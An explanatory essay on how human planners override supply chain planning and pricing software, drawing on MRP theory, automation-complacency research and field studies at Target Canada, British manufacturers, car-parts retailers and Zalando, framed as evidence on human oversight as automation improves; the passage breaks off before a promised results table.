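# When human planners stop overriding automated supply chain decisions

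## How planning software works and what an override is

Supply chain planning software forecasts what customers will buy, calculates what a company must make or purchase to meet that demand, and proposes the orders. Manufacturers began using it in the 1960s, and retailers use similar software to restock their shops. In most companies, a planner (here including buyers, merchants and vendor managers) can still change or reject what the software proposes. An override is any such change or rejection, whether of a forecast, an order, a plan or a price.

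Companies have used this arrangement for about sixty years, so it offers evidence on whether people who may correct a machine's economic decisions keep doing so, and remain able to, as the machine improves. This question, which people now ask about AI, bears on fears of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesised slow loss of human influence over the economy and other institutions as AI replaces human participation. The evidence is mixed. In many firms planners kept overriding the software for decades, many of their overrides did harm, and overriding fell most clearly where management took away planners' discretion.

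### What the software decides

Material requirements planning (MRP) starts from planned output and works out which parts are needed and when to order or make them. Kurbel (2013), in *MRP: Material Requirements Planning*, traces it to programs that computer makers sold to factories in the 1960s, including an IBM system from 1968. The program needs a bill of materials, which lists what goes into each product and how much. Kurbel gives the example of an electric motor with two bearing caps, each of which takes 0.3 kg of aluminium bar. Suppose, with invented quantities and dates, that a factory wants the caps for 500 motors in week 6. It has 300 caps in the warehouse and keeps 100 of them as safety stock, a reserve against surprises.

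| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caps needed in week 6 | 500 motors × 2 | 1,000 |
| Usable stock | 300 − 100 | 200 |
| Caps already on order, due in week 4 | | 150 |
| Caps still to make | 1,000 − 200 − 150 | 650 |
| When to start, if a batch takes 2 weeks | week 6 − 2 | week 4 |
| Aluminium needed in week 4 | 650 × 0.3 kg | 195 kg |
| When to buy it, if none is in stock and delivery takes 3 weeks | week 4 − 3 | week 1 |

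The program repeats this for every part at every level, and Kurbel mentions companies with up to 350,000 parts. A change at the top level changes the quantities needed at the levels below. If someone raises the plan by 20%, from 500 motors to 600, the factory must make 850 caps and buy 255 kg of aluminium, 31% more of each, because the stock subtracted from the amount needed has not grown.

MRP also plans quantities on the assumption that machines will be free on the planned dates. Kurbel considers that reasonable only where output is stable, demand is well known and capacity roughly matches need. Kurbel adds that many of the method's assumptions come from the American market of the 1960s and 1970s, when factories made large batches of identical goods and sold them as long as stocks lasted. Where those conditions don't hold, a planner may have useful information that the program lacks.

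Automated replenishment, software that decides when and how much stock to reorder, often uses a simpler rule. When stock falls to a set level, the reorder point, the program orders more. If a shop sells 20 tubes of toothpaste a day, the supplier takes 5 days, and the shop wants 40 tubes in reserve, then

reorder point = 20 × 5 + 40 = 140 tubes.

The reserve covers two days of late delivery at normal sales. A larger one would protect the shop better and tie up more money.

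How much to order is a separate calculation. The best-known formula balances the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of holding stock:

order quantity = √(2 × fixed cost per order × yearly demand ÷ yearly holding cost per unit).

If each order costs $50, demand is 7,300 tubes a year and holding a tube for a year costs $2, the order size that minimizes cost is about 604 tubes. Kurbel points out that ordering 50% more, or a third less, raises ordering and holding costs by only about 8%.

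Many of these calculations already include human judgement. For *A longitudinal study of material planning applications in manufacturing companies*, Jonsson and Mattsson (2006) surveyed Swedish manufacturers in 1993, 1999 and 2005. MRP was the most common method, and its use had grown. Daily planning had become typical, but companies commonly set order quantities and safety stocks by judgement and experience and did not review them often, so a new plan can still depend on a guess made years earlier. The survey methods changed after 1993, which makes the trends less certain than the overall findings.

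### Where a person can step in

A planner can change an input, usually because they know something that isn't in the software's data, such as a coming promotion. In that case, the planner raises the forecast, and the program recalculates everything that depends on it. Changing a safety stock or a delivery time works the same way but lasts longer, because it alters every later proposal for that item.

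A planner can also change the output. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Supply Chain Management, a planning run produces a list of planned orders, which become real orders only when a planner or the program "firms" them. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* describes three ways to do this. The planner can select orders and firm them by hand, the program can firm every order whose date falls within a set number of days, or a scheduled job can firm every order that matches a filter. The manual warns that uncritical use of the filter method can create "massive numbers of unwanted purchase, transfer, and production orders", and tells users to preview the list.

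An order that no planner has read goes to the supplier under automatic firming but not under manual firming. Approval is optional in either case. According to Microsoft's *View, manage, and approve planned orders*, a planner who edits an order should also mark it as approved, because otherwise the next planning run will overwrite the edit. In a company that plans daily, an unapproved edit might last only a day.

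The most drastic intervention is to switch the automation off. Target, the American retailer, did this during its failed expansion into Canada, according to the magazine Canadian Business, which interviewed close to 30 former employees. The replenishment software needed exact dimensions for every product and every shelf. In 2012 an internal team estimated that the company's Canadian product data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98–99% in the United States. Much of the data was still wrong when the first three stores opened in March 2013. Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, had the system shut off, and store staff checked each shelf in person.

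Some of Target's business analysts were later found to be switching off replenishment for individual products to make their results look better. Managers judged them on the percentage of their products in stock, and with the function off, the system did not report an empty shelf as out of stock. Two people involved in the discovery said error may also have played a part. In 2014 a new president ordered the function fully on. A team built a tool that recorded when anyone turned it off, and the company took the controls away from analysts for some products. This changed the analysts' override rights, which are the rules on who may override the system, how often and with what justification.

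### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate is the share of the software's proposals that people change. A planner who changes 300 out of 1,000 proposed orders has an override rate of 30% and an adherence (the share left unchanged) of 70%. Much of the override rate's appeal is that companies can often take it straight from their records, but by itself it is a poor measure of oversight.

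Two planners can have the same override rate but end up with very different numbers of errors. If the software makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong, a planner who corrects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2% and ends up with no errors. A planner who leaves those 20 alone and spoils 20 sound proposals also has an override rate of 2%, but ends up with 40 errors.

An override rate close to zero can mean that the software is good, that the planner has stopped looking, or that management has forbidden changes. A high rate may reflect valuable information the software lacks, bad data of the kind Target had, or needless tinkering. Tinkering with order sizes can probably go on for years unnoticed, because a moderately wrong quantity costs little. A count of changed orders also misses changes to the inputs. Planners who never change an order may still be setting safety stocks by intuition.

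It therefore helps to track skill, accountability and fallback alongside the override rate. Skill is the ability to do or judge the task, and skill erosion means losing that ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. Accountability requires a named person or body who must explain a decision, can change it and bears consequences for it. Fallback is the people, procedures and data with which an organisation carries on when its software fails. An organisation can have one of these without the others. For example, a planner who still rejects a tenth of all orders may be unable to plan a week without the software, and a manager can sign for every order without being able to judge one. Target Canada had a fallback of sorts in its shop staff, but Canadian Business describes their shelf-by-shelf checks as laborious and full of errors.

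### When checking pays

A small model shows why even a conscientious planner might stop checking. It is purely an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the chance that the checker catches the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of one check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check costs $4 of a planner's time, an uncaught error costs $200, and the planner catches half the errors. If 10% of the software's proposed orders are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $200 = $10, which is more than it costs. If the software improves and only 1% are wrong, the same check saves an average of $1 and still costs $4. Checking 1,000 proposed orders therefore goes from a net gain of $6,000 to a net loss of $3,000. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 4%.

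Manufacturers have long had a similar rule for inspecting deliveries. In the version that the statistician W. Edwards Deming published in 1986, they should inspect every unit if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). This is the model above with an inspector who catches every defect (d = 1). With the same costs, the break-even point is 2%. If the inspector misses half the defects, the break-even point doubles.

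The model is too favorable to checking in one respect, because it leaves out the harm a planner does by changing proposed orders that were correct. If the software is 99% accurate and the planner wrongly changes 2% of the correct orders at a cost of $50 each, the average harm is about $1 per order. That cancels the whole benefit of checking, even without counting the planner's time.

In another respect, the $200 figure understates the value of checking, because it is the loss on one order and a single mistake can affect thousands. Suppose a wrong delivery time in a supplier's record spoils 5,000 orders, for a loss of $1 million. Even if the chance of such a fault is one in a thousand, a check with a 50% chance of exposing it is worth $500, provided that the person who finds it can get the record corrected before the orders go out. A planner looking at one $200 order has no reason to value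 the check this way. Deming's rule does not cover this case either, because it assumes a stable process with a steady rate of defects.

Target Canada may have had a fault of this kind. One former employee told Canadian Business that Target entered the date on which goods should reach its warehouse, while some of its larger vendors read it as the date on which they should ship. Goods that the vendors considered on time kept arriving late by Target's schedule, and nobody discovered why until 2014. Other former employees said the effect was limited. Any single order would have looked normal, so checking more orders would hardly have helped unless someone also asked what the date meant.

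### Why checkers get worse

So far we have assumed that d, the share of errors a planner catches, stays at 0.5, which is doubtful. Suppose that planners stop checking and, after some years without practice, would catch only one error in ten. Then the company enters a new market, and the share of proposals that are wrong returns to 10%. A check is now worth 0.10 × 0.1 × $200 = $2, which is less than it costs, compared with $10 at the same error rate before. The company would have to rebuild its planners' skill before checking was worthwhile again.

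The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which discusses process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. It also tends to happen when something unusual is going on, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than average. Operators develop knowledge of how the process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

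Watching the computer is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge observed that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, even an attentive operator can judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable, and has no sure standard for that.

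Not all of this applies to a purchasing office. A plant operator may have minutes or seconds, whereas a planner often has hours, and Bainbridge thought people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But people lose knowledge through disuse even when they have time to think, and this seems the more relevant worry for planners. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

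Checkers may also miss more errors simply because errors are rare, even if their skill hasn't declined. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the model's terms, d fell from 0.93 to 0.70. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more likely to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. The average shift may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The effect was also stronger when people learned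 after each answer whether they had been right, which planners seldom do. Searching an image is also quite different from reviewing a purchase order, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

If the rarity of errors has only changed what planners expect, a short period with many errors might make them alert again, and Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which it did. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it. A company might avoid this problem by announcing planted errors as a drill, but a drill would not restore knowledge that a planner has lost or never had.

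Automation complacency is the reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. Psychologists often define it more strictly. Under the definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person is complacent only if they are monitoring an automated system, check it less than some proper standard requires, and perform worse as a result. The same paper reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. Much of the research concerns aviation, though a later case involved office work at an accounting firm.

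Under the stricter definition, whether a planner is complacent depends on the standard for how much checking is enough. For one flight-simulator task, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated that the best rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, so anyone who checked less because the system was reliable was making a mistake. With p × d × L, however, a lower p always weakens the case for a check. If 1% of orders are wrong and each check costs $4, a planner who skips the checks is being sensible if an error can cost at most $200, but complacent if a bad supplier record could cost $1 million.

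Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A planning department could similarly have its staff plan a few products by hand every week. That should slow the loss of skill, but it may do less for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A planner who can still work out an order by hand may therefore approve the next few hundred without reading them, particularly on a busy day.

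## Production planners and demand forecasters who kept overriding

In production planning and demand forecasting, researchers have mostly found that planners changed a large share of what the software proposed, often for little reason. In the one company that researchers revisited after many years, planners were still doing it. This suggests that the effort of checking isn't all that matters, because if it were, planners would leave more of the proposals alone as the software improved.

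### Planners who disregarded MRP

*An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (Fransoo and Wiers, 2008) compared the decisions planners took with those the system had proposed. The system's model represented reality adequately, so errors in the model would not explain the overrides. The planners still "systematically and largely" neglected the recommendations, and the neglect was greater when the planning problem was more complex.

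The effect of complexity is more surprising, because a computer's advantage over a person should grow with the number of parts and dates to reconcile, and planners might be expected to rely on it most when the problem is hard. Perhaps hard problems are also the ones where the most happens outside the data. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of how planners work with planning systems, reports that Fransoo and Wiers attributed the changes mainly to information missing from the system. The model could still be adequate if it describes the factory correctly but nobody has entered the news that a supplier phoned this morning to postpone a delivery.

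Fransoo and Wiers suggested that planners could change the system's parameters instead of its final plans, if they had the feedback to do so. Planners would then override orders less often without losing much influence.

Planners who depart from the software's proposals aren't necessarily wrong, and comparing their decisions with those proposals cannot show whose plan was better. Azani and colleagues searched the literature from 2000 onwards and found only 24 papers on how people and systems interact in production planning. Forecasts are much easier to score, because anyone who keeps the software's forecast, the planner's final forecast and the eventual sales can see which forecast was closer.

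### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

The best-known study of this kind, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain. Each company's software extrapolated past sales, and its planners could then change the result. The counts below come from the working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), and cover forecasts made one period ahead, excluding products with very low sales.

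| Company | Forecasts made | Number studied | Share planners changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | monthly | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | monthly | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household cleaning products | monthly | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, one product group | weekly | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, another product group | weekly | 43,340 | 8% |

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) put the average at 75%. Calculated from the counts, the figure is about 70% for the three manufacturers together but only 19% for all four companies, because the retailer's weekly forecasts far outnumber the others.

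The retailer's low rate probably reflects workload more than trust. Its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week. If each had spent a full 40-hour week on them, they would have had about 22 seconds per forecast. The pharmaceutical company's managers spent about 80 hours a month in 17 review meetings covering around 350 products, or nearly 14 minutes per product.

### When a change helps

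Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units for each of three products. A planner cuts the first forecast after hearing that a customer is closing a warehouse, raises the second slightly on a hunch, and raises the third because of a promotion. The second row is Fildes and Goodwin's example, and the other two are invented. Percentages are shares of actual sales.

| Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error |
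|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 420 | 180 (43%) | 30 (7%) |
| 650 | 580 | 20 (3%) | 70 (12%) |
| 900 | 700 | 100 (14%) | 200 (29%) |

The cut reduced the forecast error, while the hunch increased it. For the promotion, the planner was right that sales would rise but still doubled the error. A change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the change needed. Sales of the third product came in 100 above the software's forecast, so any increase of less than 200 would have been an improvement, but the planner added 300.

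In the four companies, raising forecasts and lowering them had very different results. The working paper reports these errors for the forecasts that planners changed:

| Forecasts changed | Mean error, software | Mean error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
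| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

On average, the changes made forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers and less accurate at the retailer. The manufacturers had a net gain of 3.6 percentage points because a large gain from lowering forecasts outweighed a sizeable loss from raising them. When manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, but a few very bad increases raised the mean error.

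The manufacturers' planners were usually right about which forecasts needed raising, but they raised them by roughly twice as much as needed. The software's forecasts for those products were typically about 10% too low, and the planners' changes left them about 9% too high. Their cuts were much more accurate, bringing forecasts that were typically 14% too high to within about 2% of actual sales.

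Part of the contrast between increases and cuts comes from how error is measured. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a reckless increase can raise the average error more than a reckless cut. Cuts also do better on medians, which are less sensitive to this, but by a smaller margin. Planners also picked the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts went the wrong way, and a wrong-way increase added 44 points to the error on average.

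Of the manufacturers' forecast changes that followed a change in the wrong direction, 33% were also wrong, and among increases the figure was 43%. These rates seem too high to be explained by expected sales arriving a month late, since the planners' next change should then usually have been right.

Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if the manufacturers had allowed planners only to cut forecasts, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. The higher figure seems to be the average over the cuts alone. Averaged over every forecast the planners changed, the improvement would be about 9 points, still two and a half times the actual gain. Fildes and Goodwin didn't recommend banning increases, since most companies need some way to allow for promotions.

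The retailer's results look worse than they were because its forecasters often estimated how much stock would cover nearly all likely demand and recorded that as their forecast. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. That looks like an error when compared with actual sales, even if 550 was a sensible amount to stock. But the forecasters had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, and other managers could easily mistake the higher figure for expected sales.

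This confusion is hard to remove with instructions. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which forecasters let targets for product availability influence their predictions, although the experimenters had told them to predict the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, high availability targets increased over-forecasting when there was a promotion.

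### Small changes and large ones

Larger changes tended to do better than small ones. In the working paper, manufacturers' increases above the median size went in the right direction 74% of the time, while those below it did so 55% of the time, little better than chance. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have good information. Small changes are more often a hedge or a tweak.

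It's less clear how much harm the small changes did. The 2009 article concluded that they often damaged accuracy. But in the working paper, cancelling the smaller half of the changes in a later part of the data did not reliably improve the forecasts. For the manufacturers' cuts, the mean error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of the small cuts had been in the right direction but too small. The stronger objection to small changes is the time they take.

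*Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021), a later analysis of the pharmaceutical company, found that increases of any size to its forecasts made them worse on average. Cuts of less than 10% reduced the error by about 3%, and cuts of 10% to 50% reduced it by about 25%.

### A larger collection of forecasts

Four companies might have been unusual, so Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, gathered public data from six studies, around 147,000 forecasts, and analysed them all in the same way. Changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Small random changes would help about as often as they harmed, so this is a weak result, although a count of products ignores how much each one gained or lost. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and cuts usually improved it,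 especially large ones.

Results vary widely around the average. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts improved. A company can't judge from the average whether its planners add value, so it has to keep its own records.

Even harmful changes can contain useful information. Fildes and colleagues found that forecasts improved when they corrected the planners' changes for bias. The 2006 working paper made such a correction by using the earlier part of each company's data to estimate how much weight its planners' changes deserved, then applying those weights to the later part. For the forecasts that the retailer's planners had raised, the mean error was 47.7% with the planners' figures, 30.3% with the software's and 27.4% with the weighted combination. For the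 manufacturers' increases, the combination was no better than the software on this measure. The paper also warned that planners might put in less effort if they knew that a formula would correct them, or exaggerate their changes to counteract it.

### Why they kept adjusting

Planners have information that the software lacks. At the food company, the household products company and the retailer, they named promotions as the main reason for changing a forecast, and some also mentioned prices, the weather or stock levels. The pharmaceutical company had to account for the outcomes of tenders and for customers who bought its products more cheaply abroad. Its software could not predict any of this, and a planner who knew that a large customer was leaving was right to override the forecast.

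Across the six datasets, however, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or carried little information. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) cites a household products manufacturer where forecasters knew of coming promotions but misjudged their effect on sales, and made large changes that did extreme damage to accuracy.

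A large error in the software's previous forecast is one reason people adjust the next one, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2024) in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*. Much of the movement in monthly sales is random, but at the pharmaceutical company's meetings managers wanted an explanation for every rise and fall in the latest three months. Asked why November had been higher than October, one replied that November was always better, then added: "Having said that we didn't last year, did we?" Someone who has an explanation for every past movement will tend to think the next one is predictable, and will put less trust in a forecast that ignores such movements.

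Paying attention to recent sales can help, though. In the four-company data, forecast changes in the same direction as the latest movement in sales cut the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 after a fall. Changes in the opposite direction made little difference.

Optimism and pressure from sales staff probably explain much of the trouble with increases. Fildes and Goodwin blame both a general tendency to expect good outcomes and the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. In the 2015 experiment, participants adjusted forecasts for promotions using written information and past sales, and they consistently underestimated the effect. The optimism in companies may therefore owe a good deal to colleagues, but the two settings differ in many ways, so this is only a guess.

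Some changes had little to do with the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin had the impression that planners sometimes tweaked a forecast to show they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, and accepted the later ones once they were tired and felt they had done enough to justify the meeting. At the pharmaceutical company, product managers gained prestige by showing their market knowledge, and could push forecasts in directions that suited them.

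Planners may also fear losing their skills. Changing forecasts could protect those skills, but only if planners can learn from the results, which requires a record of what they changed and why. In a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes. None of the four companies recorded reasons effectively, and their software made it hard to see whether past changes had helped. Their planners changed forecasts often but got little feedback, so a high override rate is poor evidence that they were keeping their skills.

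### One company over fifteen years

Most of these data are snapshots. The four-company forecasts date from 2003 to 2005, so they cannot show whether the same planners would have changed fewer forecasts as the software improved. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets still called adjustments "very common" in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (2023), but that doesn't show how any particular planner's behavior changed. The studies also measure accuracy, whereas some retail field trials measure profit.

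The software in the four companies wasn't especially good either. It used methods far from best practice, and nobody had tuned them properly. At the retailer, simply assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's gave more accurate forecasts than either the software or the planners. People kept correcting these mediocre forecasts, but that is little evidence of what they would do with excellent ones. Fransoo and Wiers's planners are a better test in that respect, because their system's model was adequate.

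The pharmaceutical company is the main case with evidence from more than one period, because Fildes and Goodwin went back 14 years after their first visits. Before the company bought forecasting software in about 1997, its staff often made forecasts by laying a ruler across a printed sales graph. The managers who chose the software voted for it by nine to one, mainly because it was easy to use. Marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts. Forecasters could drag the trend line with a mouse, or shorten the sales history until the line looked right.

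The staff's reworking of the software's forecasts barely improved their accuracy. The company had not kept the original forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin simulated them with a similar program. The median error was 14.8% for the simulated forecasts and 14.5% for the reworked ones. In the review meetings, 62% of the reworked forecasts were then changed, and only 51% of those changes were improvements. Even so, the median error across the company's recorded forecasts fell from 17.3% to 14.3%, so the meetings had some value.

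The arrangement lasted because it suited nearly everyone. The vendor could sell a standard product and leave customers to adapt the forecasts. Product managers kept their influence, and senior managers believed they were getting the output of an advanced system. Nobody measured what each step added to accuracy, so the company had no figures to support a change. Even during an official project to improve forecasting, managers were skeptical when one of the researchers suggested that the company might need a different kind of model.

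In 2011 the British subsidiary's parent company set up a central team to oversee demand forecasts, and in 2013 it chose a single system from the German software company SAP for all its regions. The subsidiary kept using its old software until 2015. A manager who led the change estimated that the new system had cut the mean error by about 7 points, but had no data to support this. Fildes and Goodwin studied the company at only two points and have no override rate for the later one, so they cannot say whether planners changed fewer forecasts than before.

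The new system stopped forecasters from altering the settings behind a forecast but still let them change the forecast itself. The same manager described forecasts for established products as "70% statistics and 30% management judgment". For new products, judgement accounted for half of the forecast.

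## Field trials of what overrides are worth in retail

Orders and prices are harder to judge than forecasts, because they change what happens next. If a shop manager doubles an order, nobody sees how the smaller order would have turned out. To address this, a few retailers have run experiments in which they ignored some of their staff's overrides. The results give some indication of what a company gains or loses when overriding stops.

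### Store managers who moved orders to quieter days

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010), an influential early study, was observational rather than experimental. It covered orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. The store managers consistently moved the software's proposed orders from peak days to earlier, quieter days.

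The software was designed to minimize costs, but it left out the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales that come from fuller shelves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it schedules 300 cases for Friday and 100 for Tuesday, and that staff can shelve 200 a day in normal hours. A manager who moves 100 of Friday's cases to Tuesday holds them three days longer. At $20 a case and a yearly holding cost of 20%, that costs about $3.30. If each case takes a minute to shelve and overtime adds $10 an hour to the wage bill, the manager saves about $17 in overtime, but software that counts only the holding cost would count the change as a loss.

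In their 2007 working paper, van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers "add value". They used the managers' past behavior to write a rule that moved orders in the same way. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. In *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, ten Hagen (2022) applied a similar idea to the distribution center of a large Dutch retail chain. On the chain's data, bringing orders forward halved the shortage of order-picking capacity without causing major problems in the stores.

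Once the software includes such a rule, managers can stop making this kind of override and the store loses nothing. But the researchers could write the rule only because managers had been free to override and the chain had kept the records. They didn't switch overriding off anywhere, so they couldn't directly measure how much money the overrides were worth.

### The outcome nobody sees

For any product, let Y(1) be the profit if the company accepts a planner's override and Y(0) the profit if it follows the software. The override is worth Y(1) − Y(0), but the company observes only one of these profits.

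Comparing the products that planners overrode with the ones they left alone can mislead, because planners choose which products to override. Suppose the overridden products earned an average of $80 each and the others $100. The overrides seem to have cost $20 per product. But planners may have stepped in where sales were already going badly, and those products might have earned only $70 each if the company had followed the software. In that case the overrides gained $10 per product. The comparison can also make planners look better than they are if they often override best-sellers.

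A randomised trial provides the missing $70 figure. Planners propose overrides as usual, and the company randomly chooses which ones to carry out. The two groups of overrides should then be similar on average, so any sizeable difference in profit comes from carrying out the overrides. It helps a great deal if planners make proposals for both groups, because otherwise the company can't tell which products in the comparison group planners would have changed.

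Statistical corrections to ordinary records may not be enough to estimate what overrides are worth. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, used data from a grocery retailer that set 389,890 random prices for 409 products over 35 weeks. They found that the price changes in typical supermarket records were not enough to recover the true effect of price on sales. The study was about prices, not overrides, but people ordinarily choose both for reasons connected with the outcome.

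Studies that use ordinary records therefore have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes one such study at a car-parts retailer. Managers there overrode 48% of the software's recommendations on which parts to stock in which stores, and in 38% of all decisions they overrode the software when they "likely shouldn't have". The 38% is an estimate because a store has no sales record for a part it never stocked. The study also found that managers gave way to pressure from independent store owners who wanted to spend less on stock. For those owners' stores, 37% of overrides reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company-owned stores.

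### Two trials with car-parts buyers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports how a retailer of replacement car parts tested its buyers' overrides. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the design. The retailer's tool flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, some stores kept the parts the buyers wanted to keep, while other stores, chosen at random, followed the tool. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

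The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. For parts in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall figure was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline.

According to George Mason University, the difference comes from private information. A new part has no sales history for the software to use. Owners take cars under warranty to dealers, who buy parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early which parts are selling. The retailer's buyers talked to those manufacturers all the time. For an old part, the software had years of sales data, and these conversations probably added little.

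A later experiment at a spare-parts chain gave a different overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested letting merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which still made the stocking decisions. Compared with automation alone, the merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

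The trial covered 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues show that about 97% of the gain came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year. Those products accounted for 83% of all gross margin, so a large share of the gain was to be expected from them. Merchants also changed the forecasts for 79% of the established products in the low-margin half, with no reliable effect on profit, and their changes clearly reduced profit in two of the ten margin groups. New products again benefited most, although they made up 3% of the total.

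The appendix also works out when changes make forecasts less erratic. Let ε be the software's error and η the merchant's change, so that the merchant's error is ε + η. The variance, which measures how widely errors scatter, is then

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance of the errors falls only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). A merchant with real information can therefore still make forecasts worse by changing them too much, as Fildes and Goodwin's planners did with promotions. In this trial, var(η) added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

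Gains in forecast accuracy did not closely match gains in profit. The merchants' changes added more profit for products from large suppliers than from small ones, but did not reliably improve the forecasts for either. A company that judged its merchants only on forecast accuracy would have missed some of the profit they added.

Overrides lost money in the 2020 experiment and made money in the later trial, possibly because the buyers overrode the software in different ways. In 2020 they rejected its final decisions, whereas in the later trial they supplied information and left the calculation to the algorithm. This explanation fits Fransoo and Wiers's suggestion that production planners should change a system's parameters instead of its plans. But the tools and the decisions also differed between the trials, and neither trial compared the two kinds of override side by side, so the explanation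 is plausible but untested.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts and chooses the discounts predicted to maximize profit within certain limits. Category managers, who may specialize in a category as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower price. They know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they set the same discount in every country. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Pricing managers had to approve the changes, but they checked only the overall level of discount, in batches that could contain thousands of products.

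*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials at Zalando. The pilot covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the worst half of the overrides, ranked by Zalando's forecast of the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the category managers. It used groups because customers might otherwise have switched from a pair of boots at full price to a similar pair at a discount.

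The larger trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups, whatever its rating. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had made an override.
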